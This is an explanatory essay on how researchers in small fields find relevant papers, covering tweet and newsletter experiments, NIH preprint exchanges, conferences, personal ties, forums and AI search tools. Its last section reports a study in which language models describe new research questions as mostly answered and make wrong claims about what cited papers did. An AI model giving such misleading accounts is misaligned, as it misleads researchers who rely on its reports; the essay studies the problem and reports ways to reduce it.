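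The cardiology researchers had reported a 12% gain, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 15%. Davis (2022), in *Desperately Seeking (Statistical) Significance*, reanalysed their data with a model that allows for the extra variation and estimated a gain of 13%, with an interval more than five times as wide, from −5 to 33%. Even if the gain was real, the day of free access rather than the tweet might have caused it.

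A preliminary report on the same trial had given a gain of 43%. Davis calculated, in The Scholarly Kitchen, that a trial of this size had only about a 15% chance of detecting a difference of one citation per paper. In a trial that small, only an unusually large difference can reach significance, so significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect. The same caution applies to the headache journal, which promoted only 24 papers. Its campaign also involved much more than social media.

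The null results are also hard to interpret. In the neurosurgery trial, the interval runs from 43% fewer citations to 5% more. A single tweet is very unlikely to have reduced citations by 43%, so much of that range probably reflects chance. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, a trial with 162 articles, found a median of one citation in both groups after a year, and counts that low make a difference hard to detect.

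### Why position raised citations and tweets apparently didn't

The two best experiments don't differ enough to show that a place at the top of a list produces citations and a tweet doesn't. The NBER study had thousands of papers but only about 104 in first place, one for each week, which is close to the 110 that Branch and colleagues tweeted. The standard error of its citation estimate was 13 percentage points. The standard error for the effect of tweets on Google Scholar citations, calculated from the p-value, is about 12 points. A rough 95% interval for that effect runs from a loss of 11% to a gain of 35%, which includes the NBER's 27%. If being first in the email had raised citations by only 12%, Feenberg and colleagues would probably not have detected the effect either.

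Branch and colleagues calculate that their 12% would have become significant with 330 tweeted papers, and their 7% with 770. Even these numbers are optimistic, because a repeat of the experiment at those sizes would have only about an even chance of reaching significance. An 80% chance would require more than twice as many papers.

The arXiv results are harder to attribute to chance, because hundreds of papers came first by accident in each area of high-energy physics. There is probably a real difference between topping such a list and appearing in a tweet, and the most obvious reason is the audience. NBER papers averaged 921 views from the weekly email, so a gain of a third is about 300 extra views, compared with 18 clicks from a tweet. Subscribers to the email have asked for economics papers, and arXiv's lists reach much of a research community on the same day. By contrast, Branch and colleagues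 write that accounts with over 10,000 followers typically have as many followers from the general public as from science, and members of the public rarely write papers.

The NBER's 29% increase can represent more extra downloads than the 3.9-fold increase from a tweet, because it covers a much longer period, while the tweet figure covers a single day. If the control papers had five downloads a day, a tweet would have brought about 22 extra downloads over two days. The NBER's 29% amounts to more than 50 extra downloads.

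*Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) measures how seeing a paper affects later citations among specialists whom journals emailed to ask for a review. People are less likely to see an invitation sent at a weekend, so the study uses the day of sending to separate the effect of seeing the invitation from the effect of prior interest. Those who saw the details of a paper cited its corresponding author 0.02 to 0.03 more times a year. At that rate, about 35 to 47 specialists would have to see a paper to produce one more such citation a year.

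If half of the 18 people who clicked on a tweet were specialists of this kind, the tweet would bring 0.6 to 0.8 extra citations over three years. Branch and colleagues found differences of 0.6 in Web of Science and 1.4 in Google Scholar. The estimate errs on the high side, because editors choose reviewers whose work is close to the subject and because it includes citations to the author's other work. Still, it suggests that a tweet could have about the expected effect without the experiment being able to detect it.

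Views and downloads measure attention, which doesn't always lead to uptake (someone using or building on the work). Haque and Ginsparg describe a randomised trial in which journals made some articles free to read. Those articles got more downloads than the others, but a year later they had no more citations. Altmetric scores, which combine mentions in the news, blogs and social media, are an even weaker sign of uptake, because tweeting about a paper raises its score whether or not anyone reads it.

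Citations also miss some uptake. Someone who drops a project after seeing that another group has already done it may never cite that group's paper. Preventing duplicate work could be one of the main benefits of a newsletter in a small field, and none of these experiments would have recorded it.

### Designing a newsletter for a small field

The effect of a paper's position on a list doesn't show how much the list itself increases citations. Suppose the first paper in a newsletter gets 13 citations and the others get 10 each. If every paper would have had 10 without the newsletter, it helped only the first. If every paper would have had 5, it at least doubled the citations of them all. First place has the same 30% advantage in both cases. The studies of arXiv, the NBER and New Economics Papers compare papers that were all on a list, so they are useful for deciding how to arrange a newsletter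 but not whether to start one.

The NBER results suggest that an email should list every paper. Papers in the last quarter of the email received about 12% fewer views than those in the first quarter, but cutting them would lose all the views the email would have brought them. However, the comparison is between papers in the same week, so it can't show whether a longer email makes people less likely to open it or read any of it. A field that produces 150 papers a year has only about 12 a month, and can probably list them all without tiring readers.

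These experiments also don't measure the value of completeness. Readers who know that a newsletter lists every paper in the field don't have to search elsewhere, as they would if it listed only what the editor liked. Unless the editor states the rule for inclusion and applies it to grey literature too, readers will assume that the list covers more than it does.

Making entries shorter probably won't remove the effect of list order. Both the NBER email and New Economics Papers put a compact list of titles before the abstracts, and readers still favoured the papers near the top.

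An editor can order papers to help readers or try to remove the effect of the order. After seeing the results, the NBER began randomising the order separately for each email in September 2015. This is fairer to authors, but it discards information. Haque and Ginsparg report that some arXiv users objected to randomising because papers that authors had pushed to the top tended to be worth reading. An editor who knows the field may be an even better guide. In a field of a hundred people, though, the editor is likely to be a friend, colleague or rival of many of the authors, and a fixed order gives the editor's preferences a lot of influence.

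A reasonable compromise is to put one or two papers at the top, with a sentence on who should read each and why, and to shuffle the rest separately for each subscriber. With 100 subscribers and 12 papers to shuffle, each paper would come first in the shuffled part for about eight people. Each paper is then more likely to get a close reader, who in a small field may know who else needs it. If everyone gets the same order, most of the extra attention goes to the same paper. Software that can't shuffle for each subscriber could send a few versions in different orders.

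Highlighting more than a couple of papers has a downside for the field. Haque and Ginsparg point out that a news site gains by steering readers towards popular articles, because it can show them more advertisements. A scholarly site that concentrates attention on fewer papers may harm authors and readers. It could also lead more groups to pick the same questions.

A newsletter could also list papers more than once. On the day arXiv announced them, almost all the astrophysics papers in Haque and Ginsparg's data had at least ten downloads. After ten days, fewer than 1% had that many on any one day. Someone who was travelling or finishing a grant application that week could easily have missed a paper for good. A yearly issue that groups the same papers by topic would take little extra work and give readers a second chance to find them, although none of these experiments tested one.

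Citations are too slow and too noisy to show whether a small newsletter works. The NBER needed two years of emails to 23,000 people to produce an estimate that was only just significant. But an editor could directly test whether the newsletter makes readers aware of papers. The editor would randomly choose 20 of the next 40 papers to include now and hold the other 20 for the following issue, which would delay them by a month. Before that issue, 60 readers would say which of the 40 they had heard of. The difference between the two groups of papers would estimate how much the newsletter increases awareness. A few invented titles in the questionnaire would show how often people claim to know papers they have never seen.

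## Colleagues, forums and telling authors directly

A colleague who knows what a researcher is working on can send her a paper and explain why it matters to her project, while a newsletter editor has to guess what many readers need. This help is hard to measure because it leaves few records, and it only reaches people who have such colleagues.

### Who is connected to whom

The sociologist Diana Crane built on the work of Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science who studied citation networks. According to The Science and Society Blog's *Diana Crane* (2011), she used "invisible college" for an elite group of productive scientists at the centre of communication in a research area. Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* quotes her 1972 definition, "a communication network of a subgroup of researchers within a research area". An invisible college is narrower than the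 whole informal network, which also includes people outside the elite group who are in touch with it.

In a 1969 paper, Crane analysed the contacts that scientists in one research area reported. A tie to even one highly productive scientist connected less productive scientists to a large network, so a newcomer may need only one such contact to start hearing about new work. Respondents named people with no publications in the area as often as people with some, so the network also extended into other fields.

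*Informal communication among scientists in sleep research* (Crawford, 1971) found that 73% of the scientists in that specialty belonged to an informal network. Its core members had far more contacts than the rest, and information that reached them could pass to 95% of the network, or 69% of all the scientists. A paper that circulated only through the core could therefore have missed about three in ten of the specialty's scientists, even if everyone passed it on.

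As Quality Research International points out, this research doesn't explain how invisible colleges form, and it tacitly assumes that a fast-growing science will have one. People in a new field may have to create the contacts deliberately.

### Preprints by post

*The prehistory of biology preprints* (Cobb, 2017) describes how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tried to turn informal networks into a service in 1961. A scientist sent the NIH a "memo", which could be a paper, a comment or an unpublished finding, and the NIH copied it without review and mailed it to everyone in the same Information Exchange Group. The first group had 32 members, who studied how cells produce energy. By the end, there were seven groups with 3,663 members in 46 countries, and the NIH had circulated 2,561 memos.

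*Informal Communication Among Scientists* (Heenan and Weeks, 1971) lists the conditions of membership. Members agreed to send work as well as receive it, though each could decide what to send and when. They also promised to treat a finding in a memo as a personal communication and to credit its author if a question of priority arose.

The groups closed in 1967. Immunologists had voted 56 to 39 to stop circulating papers through theirs, and in September 1966 the editors of leading biochemistry journals agreed to refuse any paper that had already circulated as a memo. The NIH, however, said it was closing the groups because it had shown that the idea could work and they had outgrown its facilities. Delays had reached two months, and the projected cost was over $400,000 a year. David Green, who chaired the first group, thought the editors feared losing prestige to a service that delivered the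 same papers six months to a year earlier.

The editors' decision would probably have been enough by itself, since few scientists would circulate a paper if that meant they couldn't publish it. Neither problem has to stop a small field today. Many journals now accept papers that have appeared as preprints, and about three quarters of the groups' costs were for printing and postage.

One group survived. Its 250 members studied interferon, a protein involved in defence against viruses, and voted to continue. They limited memos to eight pages, printed them at reduced size, and kept going until at least the late 1970s.

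Cobb reports that 94% of survey respondents said a memo had improved a research decision, but that appears to be 456 of the 483 people who answered that question. The NIH had sent the questionnaire to all 3,663 members and 1,077 replied, so the 456 are 42% of those who replied and 12% of the membership. Only 235 people, 6% of members, cited a memo that had prevented unnecessary duplication. The true share could be higher, because the question asked people to identify memos by number and few could have remembered the numbers.

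An earlier survey of the interferon group had a much better response, with 120 replies from 150 members. Almost half (48%) said the exchange had prevented unnecessary duplication, and 57% said it had given them new leads sooner. Heenan and Weeks criticise the questions for making the expected answer obvious, so these figures are probably too high.

The number of memos doesn't fully explain how much people read. Members of the largest group, on nucleic acids and the genetic code, received about 15 a week and read no further than the summary of two thirds of them. But members of the group on computer simulation received fewer than one a week and didn't read them any more thoroughly. Members read most in the groups on interferon and blood clotting, where the NIH thought their interests were most alike. So members of a small field who work on unrelated questions may ignore even a short list.

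The groups failed to encourage discussion, which was one of their aims along with speed. About 80% of memos were articles, and journals had already accepted a third of those. In the interferon survey, only 12% of respondents mentioned valuable comments on manuscripts as a benefit.

Physicists tried a cheaper system. Under a 1966 proposal, a Physics Information Exchange would have sent one copy of each preprint to a library instead of sending copies to every scientist. After journal editors objected, the exchange ran for a trial year mainly as a list of new preprints, and readers had to write to the authors for copies. In 1969 the library of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center helped start a more lasting service, Preprints in Particles and Fields, which had about 1,600 subscribers within a year.

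Whether a researcher received a preprint early still depended on where they worked and how senior they were. Ginsparg (2017), in *Preprint Déjà Vu*, says he created arXiv in 1991 partly to remove this unfairness. He wrote the first version in a couple of afternoons, for a community he expected to submit about a hundred papers a year, and thought people would need it for about three months. arXiv began at the scale of a small field, and copying its original design today would take very little money.

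### A conference that didn't happen

In 2012 the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting because of Hurricane Isaac, less than 48 hours before it was due to begin. The programme was already complete, so we know which papers would have been presented. In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, de Leon and McQuillin (2018) compared these papers with those from the three previous meetings. To account for other changes in 2012, they also looked at how papers from a similar conference in the Midwest, which went ahead every year, fared over the same period. Their data cover 29,142 papers.

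Within four years, 14.5% of the papers from the cancelled meeting had been cited at least once. The cancellation lowered that share by an estimated 5.7 percentage points, so about 20% would have been cited if the meeting had taken place, or nearly 40% more papers.

But much of that increase may not come from people hearing about the papers. Most were unfinished drafts, and only 27% of all the conference papers were on Google Scholar two years after the 2012 meetings. Presenting a draft can prompt its author to improve it, finish it and put it online. The cancellation reduced citations from conference participants and citations from everyone else by similar proportions, both estimated at about 45% of the average. If the main benefit came from the audience learning about a paper, citations from participants should have fallen by a larger proportion.

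Some evidence suggests a direct effect on awareness within individual sessions. The estimated reduction in citations from the chair, the discussants and the other presenters was about 100% of the average, but only marginally significant. The effect was clearer for authors who already had several publications, citations or a paper in a top journal. Less established authors also gained citations, but apparently because their papers improved.

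Everyone registered for the cancelled meeting received a printed programme, so the comparison is between meeting in person and having a list of titles. It suggests that a meeting of 3,000 people adds little awareness except among the few people who share a session. A workshop in a small field may have only one session, with everyone in it, so the effect within sessions is more relevant there, though it is less certain.

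The cancellation also reduced later collaboration. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reports that the participants went on to write 548 papers together, 76 fewer than expected. Attending raised the chance of later working with another participant from 13.2% to 15.6%. The loss was greatest for people at distant institutions who did closely related research, and who may otherwise duplicate each other's work.

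### Personal ties among mathematicians

Mathematicians keep unusually good records of who supervised whom. *Geography, Ties, and Knowledge Flows* (Head, Li and Minondo, 2019) combines these records with employment histories and 29,404 citations. It compares each citing paper with others from the same year and subfield that could have cited the same earlier work but didn't, so neither the earlier work's general popularity nor a broad shared subject can explain the results.

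One study examined fourteen kinds of tie between researchers, such as having written a paper together or having had the same supervisor. On average, a tie raised the odds of a citation by 80%, or by 46% with the strictest controls for subject. Mathematicians cited their supervisors' papers at about four times the usual odds. These increases are large, but the probability of any particular citation is still small because a paper cites very few of the papers it could.

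If ties work by making people aware of papers, they should matter most for papers that are hard to come across. The table gives the increase in odds from an average tie, calculated from the study's estimates.

| Earlier paper | Harder to come across | Easier to come across |
|---|---|---|
| Three citations or fewer, against more than three | 113% | 86% |
| Up to nine years old, against older | 105% | 72% |
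| In a different field, against the same field | 121% | 77% |

Loyalty between friends could also produce this pattern, although Head and colleagues argue that it wouldn't. Suppose strangers have a 2% chance of citing a well-known paper and a 1% chance of citing an obscure one, and friends add one percentage point to each out of courtesy. The odds then rise by about half for the well-known paper and double for the obscure one, even though everyone knew about both. People may also cite a friend's theorem because they trust the proof.

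Better evidence comes from the Joint Mathematics Meetings, a large annual conference. Taking part in the same meeting had a negligible effect on whether one mathematician cited another, but the odds of a citation were 8.3 times higher if the cited paper was presented there. Friendship or shared habits alone wouldn't explain that difference. However, mathematicians choose which meetings to attend, so some may have gone because they already knew about the work.

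Ties remained at least as important as searching got easier. A tie raised the odds by 72% around 1990 and by 94% around 2007, when mathematicians had arXiv and Google Scholar. Distance between authors, by contrast, no longer had a significant effect after 2004 once the study allowed for ties. The data end in 2009, so they can't show whether language models have changed this.

In a field of a hundred people, most members probably have some connection to most of the others. Those without connections will mainly be newcomers and researchers in neighbouring fields, and members of a small field have to make an effort to reach them.

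### Asking in one's own words

A researcher who doesn't know whom to ask can post the question on a forum such as MathOverflow, a website for research mathematicians where anyone can answer. A good answer may be a new argument or just a reference to a paper that settles the question.

Asking on a forum can work where a search fails because the person asking doesn't need to know the right term. She can describe the problem, give an example and say what she has tried. An analyst who knew about both entire and subharmonic functions, for example, might have recognised the answer to Problem 515 on the Erdős site at once. The thread would then contain both terms, so the next person could find it by searching for either.

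If a hundred people read a question on a forum and each has an independent 2% chance of recognising the answer, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. Asking three well-chosen colleagues who each have a 10% chance gives only 27%. But if all hundred readers learned the subject from the same papers, their chances are far from independent, and most of them add very little. Researchers in a small field would do well to post some of their questions where people from neighbouring fields will read them, as well as on their own forum, such as the Alignment Forum.

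A forum only helps people who know they have a question and are willing to reveal it. Structural biologists who worry about being scooped might not want to ask. A lack of replies is also hard to interpret, since there may be no published answer, or the one person who knows it may not have checked the forum that week.

The share of answers that consist of a reference would be a useful measure of how often asking works after searching fails, but only if the people asking had searched first.

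### Notification norms

A *notification norm* is a shared expectation that researchers tell particular people about new or overlapping work. Members of the NIH groups agreed in writing to send each other their work, but most such norms are informal.

| Practice | Who hears about the work | Who may not |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a preprint to the people it cites | Authors whose work the sender already knows | Authors of relevant work that the sender missed |
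| Writing to authors whose projects overlap | People who might otherwise repeat the work | Anyone who hasn't announced a project |
| Asking an author to add a missing citation | The author, and later readers if the author agrees | People who have already read the paper |
| Automatic citation alerts | Authors whom the new paper cites | Authors whom it should have cited but didn't |

Sending a preprint to the people it cites can help the sender as well, because they are well placed to notice what it is missing. This works best before publication, when adding a reference is easy. A specific question, such as whether anyone has already proved a certain lemma, will probably get more replies than a paper sent with just a polite note.

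Writing to people whose work overlaps with yours is more valuable the earlier you do it, but also riskier for you. Two groups that discover an overlap at the start can divide the problem or work together. By the time both have a draft, they can do little more than cite each other and agree on when to publish. The NIH groups' rule about credit was a sensible way to reduce the risk, and a small field could adopt it.

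Asking an author to cite one's own work is awkward because the person asking benefits. The author may add the reference to be polite, so the citation may not show that the earlier work was relevant. It helps to identify the overlapping result and let the author decide. A third person who knows both papers can make the same request without seeming self-interested.

Citation alerts require no effort or tact, but two groups that don't cite each other won't receive alerts about each other's papers.

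Good figures on how often researchers do these things, or how recipients respond, are hard to find. Scientists do write to strangers for help. Kang and colleagues mention, from earlier research, the practice of emailing prominent experts in another field to ask for references, but that doesn't show how well it works.

The closest causal estimate comes from the study of journals' invitations to review a paper. If twenty specialists read an author's email and responded as researchers did to those invitations, the author would gain about one extra citation every two years. An email from a stranger may have less effect than a journal's invitation, but one that explains the connection to the recipient's project may have more.

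The experiment with Semantic Scholar's alerts gives some idea of what to put in such a message. Some emails mentioned a citation link, for instance that a paper cited two others in the user's library, and some mentioned a familiar author. The citation lines could be added to 9% of recommendations, more than twice as many as the author lines, but they increased clicks by less. Users who saw the author lines also opened 13% more of the emails overall. A person's name seems to attract more attention than a citation link, but software wrote these messages, and an email from a colleague could have a different effect.

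*ComLittee* (Kang, Soliman and colleagues, 2023) tested software in which users save authors they trust and receive recommendations based on those authors' work and connections. In a laboratory study with 16 people, users found relevant papers more efficiently than with a system centred on papers, and found the papers more interesting. In a small field, a reader could save nearly every author in it, so the system would be most useful for following the few people outside the field whose work is relevant to it.

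A norm of telling colleagues about new papers needn't create much email. If a field of a hundred people produces 150 papers a year and authors email ten people in the field about each one, the average member receives 15 emails a year. Emailing everyone would raise that to almost three a week, which a newsletter could handle better.

### The case against relying on contact

The most serious objection is that relying on contacts favours people who already have them. When the NIH invited Francis Crick to join a group in 1961, he was "strongly opposed", although he had spent years circulating papers in a private network of his own. Sydney Brenner, another leading molecular biologist, replied that existing informal contacts were sufficient. They probably were for him, but they might not have been for a student in another country. In the mathematics study, 51% of pairs with a tie lived in the same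 country, compared with 16% of pairs without one, so people who rely on their ties will hear more about work done in their own country.

How unfair this is depends on how people make contact. About 42% of the NIH groups' members were outside the United States, and Green said scientists in some communist countries were as well informed as Americans. The cancelled conference would have helped less established authors the most overall, even though the extra citations from people in the same session went mainly to established ones. In the Semantic Scholar experiment, mentioning familiar authors didn't shift clicks towards papers by higher-status authors. Open lists and meetings seem to spread contact fairly widely, and much more widely than private correspondence.

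Private exchange also leaves no record for people who arrive later, so they may not know which discussions to ask about. The NIH didn't send the groups' memos to libraries, and nobody indexed them. Cobb writes that no archive of the groups survives, nor even a list of the documents they circulated. Many of the papers later appeared in journals, but the comments and technical notes may be lost.

Researchers in the same field have probably read much of the same work, so a contact in another field is likely to be more useful for discovery than one more contact in their own. After the 2012 cancellation, new collaborations were more likely to form within existing groups of co-authors, so meeting in person had been helping researchers find collaborators outside those groups. The scientists in Crane's study named as many contacts from outside their area as from within it, and ties between mathematicians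 mattered more for papers in other fields. Clancy describes a similar pattern in patents. Inventors cite another country's patents more when more people from their own country have moved there, and the effect is stronger when the two countries specialise in different technologies.

The lack of a record is the easiest of these problems to fix. When someone mentions a relevant paper in an email or conversation, either person can post the question and the reference on a public page, leaving out anything confidential. This takes a few minutes and lets people outside the exchange find the paper too.

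## Search engines and language models

A researcher can now describe a problem to an AI search tool in her own words and get a written answer with references. This is a little like asking on a forum, except that the answer is based only on papers the tool can access and what its model learned in training.

Most tools that search for papers and use a language model to report on them work in four steps. They start with an *index*, a store of records that usually hold a title and an abstract and sometimes the full text. They match the question against those records by shared words or similar meaning. They rank the matches and keep the top 20 or 100. A language model then reads some of these and writes a report. An *agent* is a model that runs several searches, choosing each one based on the results of the last. If a paper isn't in the index, no later step can recover it unless the model happens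 to produce it from its training data.

### What the index contains

Walters (2025), in *Comparing Conventional and Alternative Mechanisms of Discovering and Accessing the Scientific Literature*, searched for 875 known documents from seven disciplines, including chemistry, economics and psychology. The search covered 15 resources, including library databases, academic social networks and pirate sites. Google Scholar, the free database OpenAlex and a university library's combined search had the most complete records. Google Scholar alone covered more than all of that university's databases together, and many single-subject databases covered their subjects very incompletely.

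Conventional databases index everything in selected journals and miss papers published elsewhere. Google Scholar and OpenAlex collect records from across the web, so they should give better coverage of fields that publish outside journals. A failed search in a subject database is therefore weak evidence that no relevant work exists. But Walters studied large, established disciplines, so the results don't show how well any of these resources covers forum posts. Looking up a known document is also easier than finding one you only suspect exists.

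Some records contain too little text for a search to match. According to *Analyzing the Utility of Openalex to Identify Studies for Systematic Reviews*, OpenAlex lost many abstracts of closed-access articles after requests from Springer Nature in 2022 and Elsevier in 2024. Google Scholar has wide coverage but limited controls. *A comparison of preprint search aggregators* credits it with 6.5 of the 13 features it treats as essential. Google Scholar can't restrict a search to abstracts or export results in bulk, which makes it a poor tool for building a complete list of a field's papers.

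### Matching by words and by meaning

Keyword search scores a paper by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. A search for "troglobite" misses papers that use only the phrase "obligate cave-dweller". Semantic search compares *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts. The model is trained to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings.

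Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the model turns "troglobite" into (0.9, 0.1), "obligate cave-dweller" into (0.8, 0.2) and "antibiotic dosing" into (0.1, 0.9). The usual measure of similarity treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The two cave terms score 0.99, while "troglobite" and "antibiotic dosing" score 0.22. A search for either cave term would find papers that use the other.

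Embeddings also help when unrelated papers share a name. In *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) found that shared names between papers on different topics grew more than fourfold in AI-related papers from 2020–2022 to 2026. Sharing a name made a paper 25.7 percentage points harder to identify with a keyword search of titles, but only 6.9 points harder with an embedding search of titles and abstracts. Some of that difference may come from the abstracts, which the keyword search didn't use.

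### Searching for a result instead of a document

An abstract may not mention the lemma that a mathematician needs, as with several of the old answers to Erdős problems. TheoremSearch, built by Alexander and colleagues, therefore indexes 9.2 million separate theorems, lemmas and other statements, nearly all from arXiv. A language model describes each statement in about a line of English without symbols, and the system compares the embedding of a query with the embeddings of these descriptions. With the smallest embedding model they tried, using descriptions instead of mathematical notation raised the share of searches that returned the right theorem in the top 20 results from 9% to 25%.

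Three mathematicians wrote 111 test queries from memory, each describing a result they knew.

| Tool | Right theorem in top 20 | Right paper in top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| TheoremSearch | 45.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.0% | Not reported |
| ChatGPT 5.2 with search | 19.8% | Not reported |
| Google, limited to arXiv | Can't return theorems | 37.8% |
| arXiv's own search | Can't return theorems | 2.7% |

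Newer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini would probably do better. Alexander and colleagues also checked that every target was in their collection, so TheoremSearch's scores don't count index failures, the kind that occurred in Porto's test with withdrawn papers.

*Matlas* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar engine with 8.07 million statements from 435,000 journal papers and 1,900 textbooks. The engine differs mainly in how it handles statements that make no sense alone, such as a theorem that begins "under the assumptions of Lemma 2". It works out which statements in a document depend on which others, then goes through them in order, adding the necessary definitions and assumptions to each one before computing its embedding. The paper gives no retrieval scores, so it isn't clear whether this works better than short descriptions.

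Matlas draws on 180 selected journals. To qualify, a journal had to have published at least 100 papers between 2007 and 2021 and received more than 50 citations to those papers in the proceedings of the International Congress of Mathematicians. A small specialty's own journal could easily miss both thresholds.

A small field could build something like TheoremSearch. Processing TheoremSearch's collection, which came from roughly 590,000 papers, cost about $6,000, or about a cent per paper. At that rate, processing 1,000 papers would cost about ten dollars, though someone would also need to spend time setting it up. It would be harder in a field without theorems, because authors there don't mark off their claims in a way that software can easily extract.

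### Finding the same idea in another field

Embeddings work well for matching synonyms but less well for matching papers from two fields that use the same method for different purposes. Engineers call one method for estimating a changing quantity a Kalman filter, while geoscientists call it data assimilation. *Same Problem, Different Field* (Kulikowski, 2026) collected 109 papers from 18 such families of methods. Four embedding models trained on scientific papers did worse at matching these papers across fields than simple word counts did. The models learn to group papers by topic and citation, which papers from separate fields may not share.

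Kulikowski then had a language model rewrite each paper as a description of what it computes, without naming the field or the method. For papers already known to have a match, this raised average precision, a score that rewards putting the right papers near the top, from 0.222 to 0.513. In a messier collection of 501 papers, with the planted pairs left out, three language models judged 8 of the top 30 suggestions genuine, compared with none of 30 random pairs. A reader could check all 30 suggestions, though many would be false leads.

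In *Cross-Pollination Retrieval*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how often programs could find the one useful paper among 151 candidates for each of 1,300 problems from 26 fields. One problem comes from the paper that introduced diffusion models, now a common way to generate images, and the useful paper for it is about moving a physical system from one equilibrium to another. The best of eleven search programs ranked the useful paper in its top ten 26% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a language model that read and compared the candidates, did so 81% of the time.

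The comparison somewhat favours the language model, because many of the wrong candidates were papers that search programs had ranked highly, and another language model had decided which papers counted as useful. Still, such a large gap suggests that models can often recognise a useful paper from another field when given it.

A small field may produce no more papers in a year than there were candidates in this test. A model could read all the abstracts and skip the matching step, though it couldn't do the same for every neighbouring field.

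### What a ranking leaves out

Some tools recommend papers without a search query. Pandey, Kwon and Yu (2026), in *MUSES*, tested how well this can work. For each researcher, a program used only her publications up to a certain date to rank up to 2.33 million earlier works. The main score counted works cited in her next paper that she had never cited before.

They used two measures. *Reach* is the share of researchers whose top 100 contains at least one such work. *Coverage* is the share of each researcher's works that appear in the top 100, averaged over all researchers. Here is an invented example.

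| Researcher | Newly cited works | Found in top 100 | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| B | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0% |

The program found something for one of the three researchers, so reach is 33%. Coverage is the average of 30%, 0% and 0%, which is 10%.

Across 134,314 cases, the embedding program SPECTER2-Proximity had a reach of 32%, meaning it found at least one relevant work in 32% of cases. Its coverage, the average share of relevant works found, was 9% across all cases and about 29% in the cases where it found any. Listing the most cited papers gave a reach of only 5%, so someone's past publications are useful evidence of what they will need. But a reader who treats the program's top 100 results as a reading list will miss most of the relevant work. Even with a list of 1,000, coverage was only 21%.

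Adding the next paper's title raised reach by 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on which works counted as targets, and adding the abstract raised it by another 10 to 12. If a recommender accepts a project description, a researcher should therefore provide one. The gain may be smaller in practice, because an early working title is vaguer than a finished paper's title.

Pandey and colleagues also asked authors which works had shaped their papers. Of the 839 works named, 89 (11%) were missing from the paper's own reference list. Authors knew about these works but didn't cite them, a part of the citation gap that is rarely measured.

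### Agents that search and read

Several tests from the second half of 2026 let agents run their own searches. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inspire*, gave agents a research problem from a published paper without its solution, and checked whether they found the earlier works the paper had built on. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ScholarCatalyst*, asked 184 computer scientists which earlier papers had helped their projects or could have. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, used questions that each have one paper as the answer. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) covers a much narrower task, finding articles from before 2005 on how calcium binds to a heart protein.

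| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | At least one work for 72% of problems, but 21.5% of the works on average |
| Ding and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Sol | At least one work for 56% of problems, but 12% of the works on average |
| Kim and colleagues | Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% of the helpful papers in the top 20 |
| Li and Zhao | GPT-5.6-Luna | Right paper for 25% of questions |
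| *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus* | GPT-5.5 | 39% of the articles that experts had listed |

Like the programs in MUSES, Claude Opus 5 was much better at finding one useful work than at finding most of them. Of the problems with at least three useful works, it found three or more for only 32%.

Test results differ on where agents lose papers. Ding and colleagues found that the largest loss came at the start, because useful works never appeared in the search results. In Li and Zhao's test, by contrast, GPT-5.6-Luna's keyword searches returned the right paper for 88% of questions, but for about half of all questions the agent never opened that paper and gave a wrong answer. Even when the paper first appeared among the top five results, the agent failed to open it 47% of the time.

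The difference probably comes from the tasks. Li and Zhao's questions contained details that an agent could search for, and their index included the full text of the target papers. Someone with an unsolved problem doesn't yet know which words the useful paper contains. Making Li and Zhao's agent read before searching again didn't raise its score either, because it got 60 more questions right but 60 others wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

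More searching doesn't help much if every search uses the same kind of matching. In the ScholarCatalyst test, a single embedding search found 48% of the helpful papers. The best agent built on the older models GPT-4.1 and o3 could use the same search but found only 42%. Claude Fable 5.1 did slightly better, but it may have seen the finished papers in training. The helpful papers were no more similar to the question than related papers that the authors had rejected.

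An agent can also follow citations. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) reports that a system that reads the whole starting paper and follows citation links had about ten times the recall of ordinary keyword search. This is chaining, so it still can't connect groups of papers that don't cite each other.

Most of these tests use works that somebody had already found and cited, so they can't show whether an agent would find a relevant paper that everyone in a field has missed. ScholarCatalyst comes closest, because its authors could also credit papers they hadn't known about at the time.

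### Asking whether a question is new

A tool can find the right papers and still describe them misleadingly. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 questions from papers that a conference on language models had just accepted. The papers came out after the models were trained, and Zyskind excluded them from the search results. When asked for a yes or no, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra judged 98% of the questions unstudied. When it was simply asked to check whether someone had already studied the question, only 8% of the answers said plainly that nobody had. Most of the others said the question was open but described most of the work as already done in related papers.

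All six leading models had a gap of at least 30 percentage points between their judgments and their ordinary answers. In a comparison of 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps. The models also exaggerated what papers had done. On the 40 new questions, they made 43 claims that a cited paper came close to answering the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When the models checked those papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34.

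Zyskind used these separate checks to rebuild the answers. Each new answer starts with the yes-or-no judgment and then explains what the closest paper leaves unanswered. This raised GPT-6-Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. Telling models to put their judgment first raised the share much less, because they then described the question as partly answered.

Someone checking novelty can get much of this benefit by rewording the request. Of the wordings Zyskind tried, "Is this research question novel?" produced the largest gap. On another set of 30 open questions, asking which published studies had addressed the question and what they found raised the share of plain answers from GPT-6-Astra from 3% to 80%. It also makes sense to ask for a separate yes or no and to have the model check each supposedly close paper individually, since a vague "partly studied" is a poor reason to drop a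 project.

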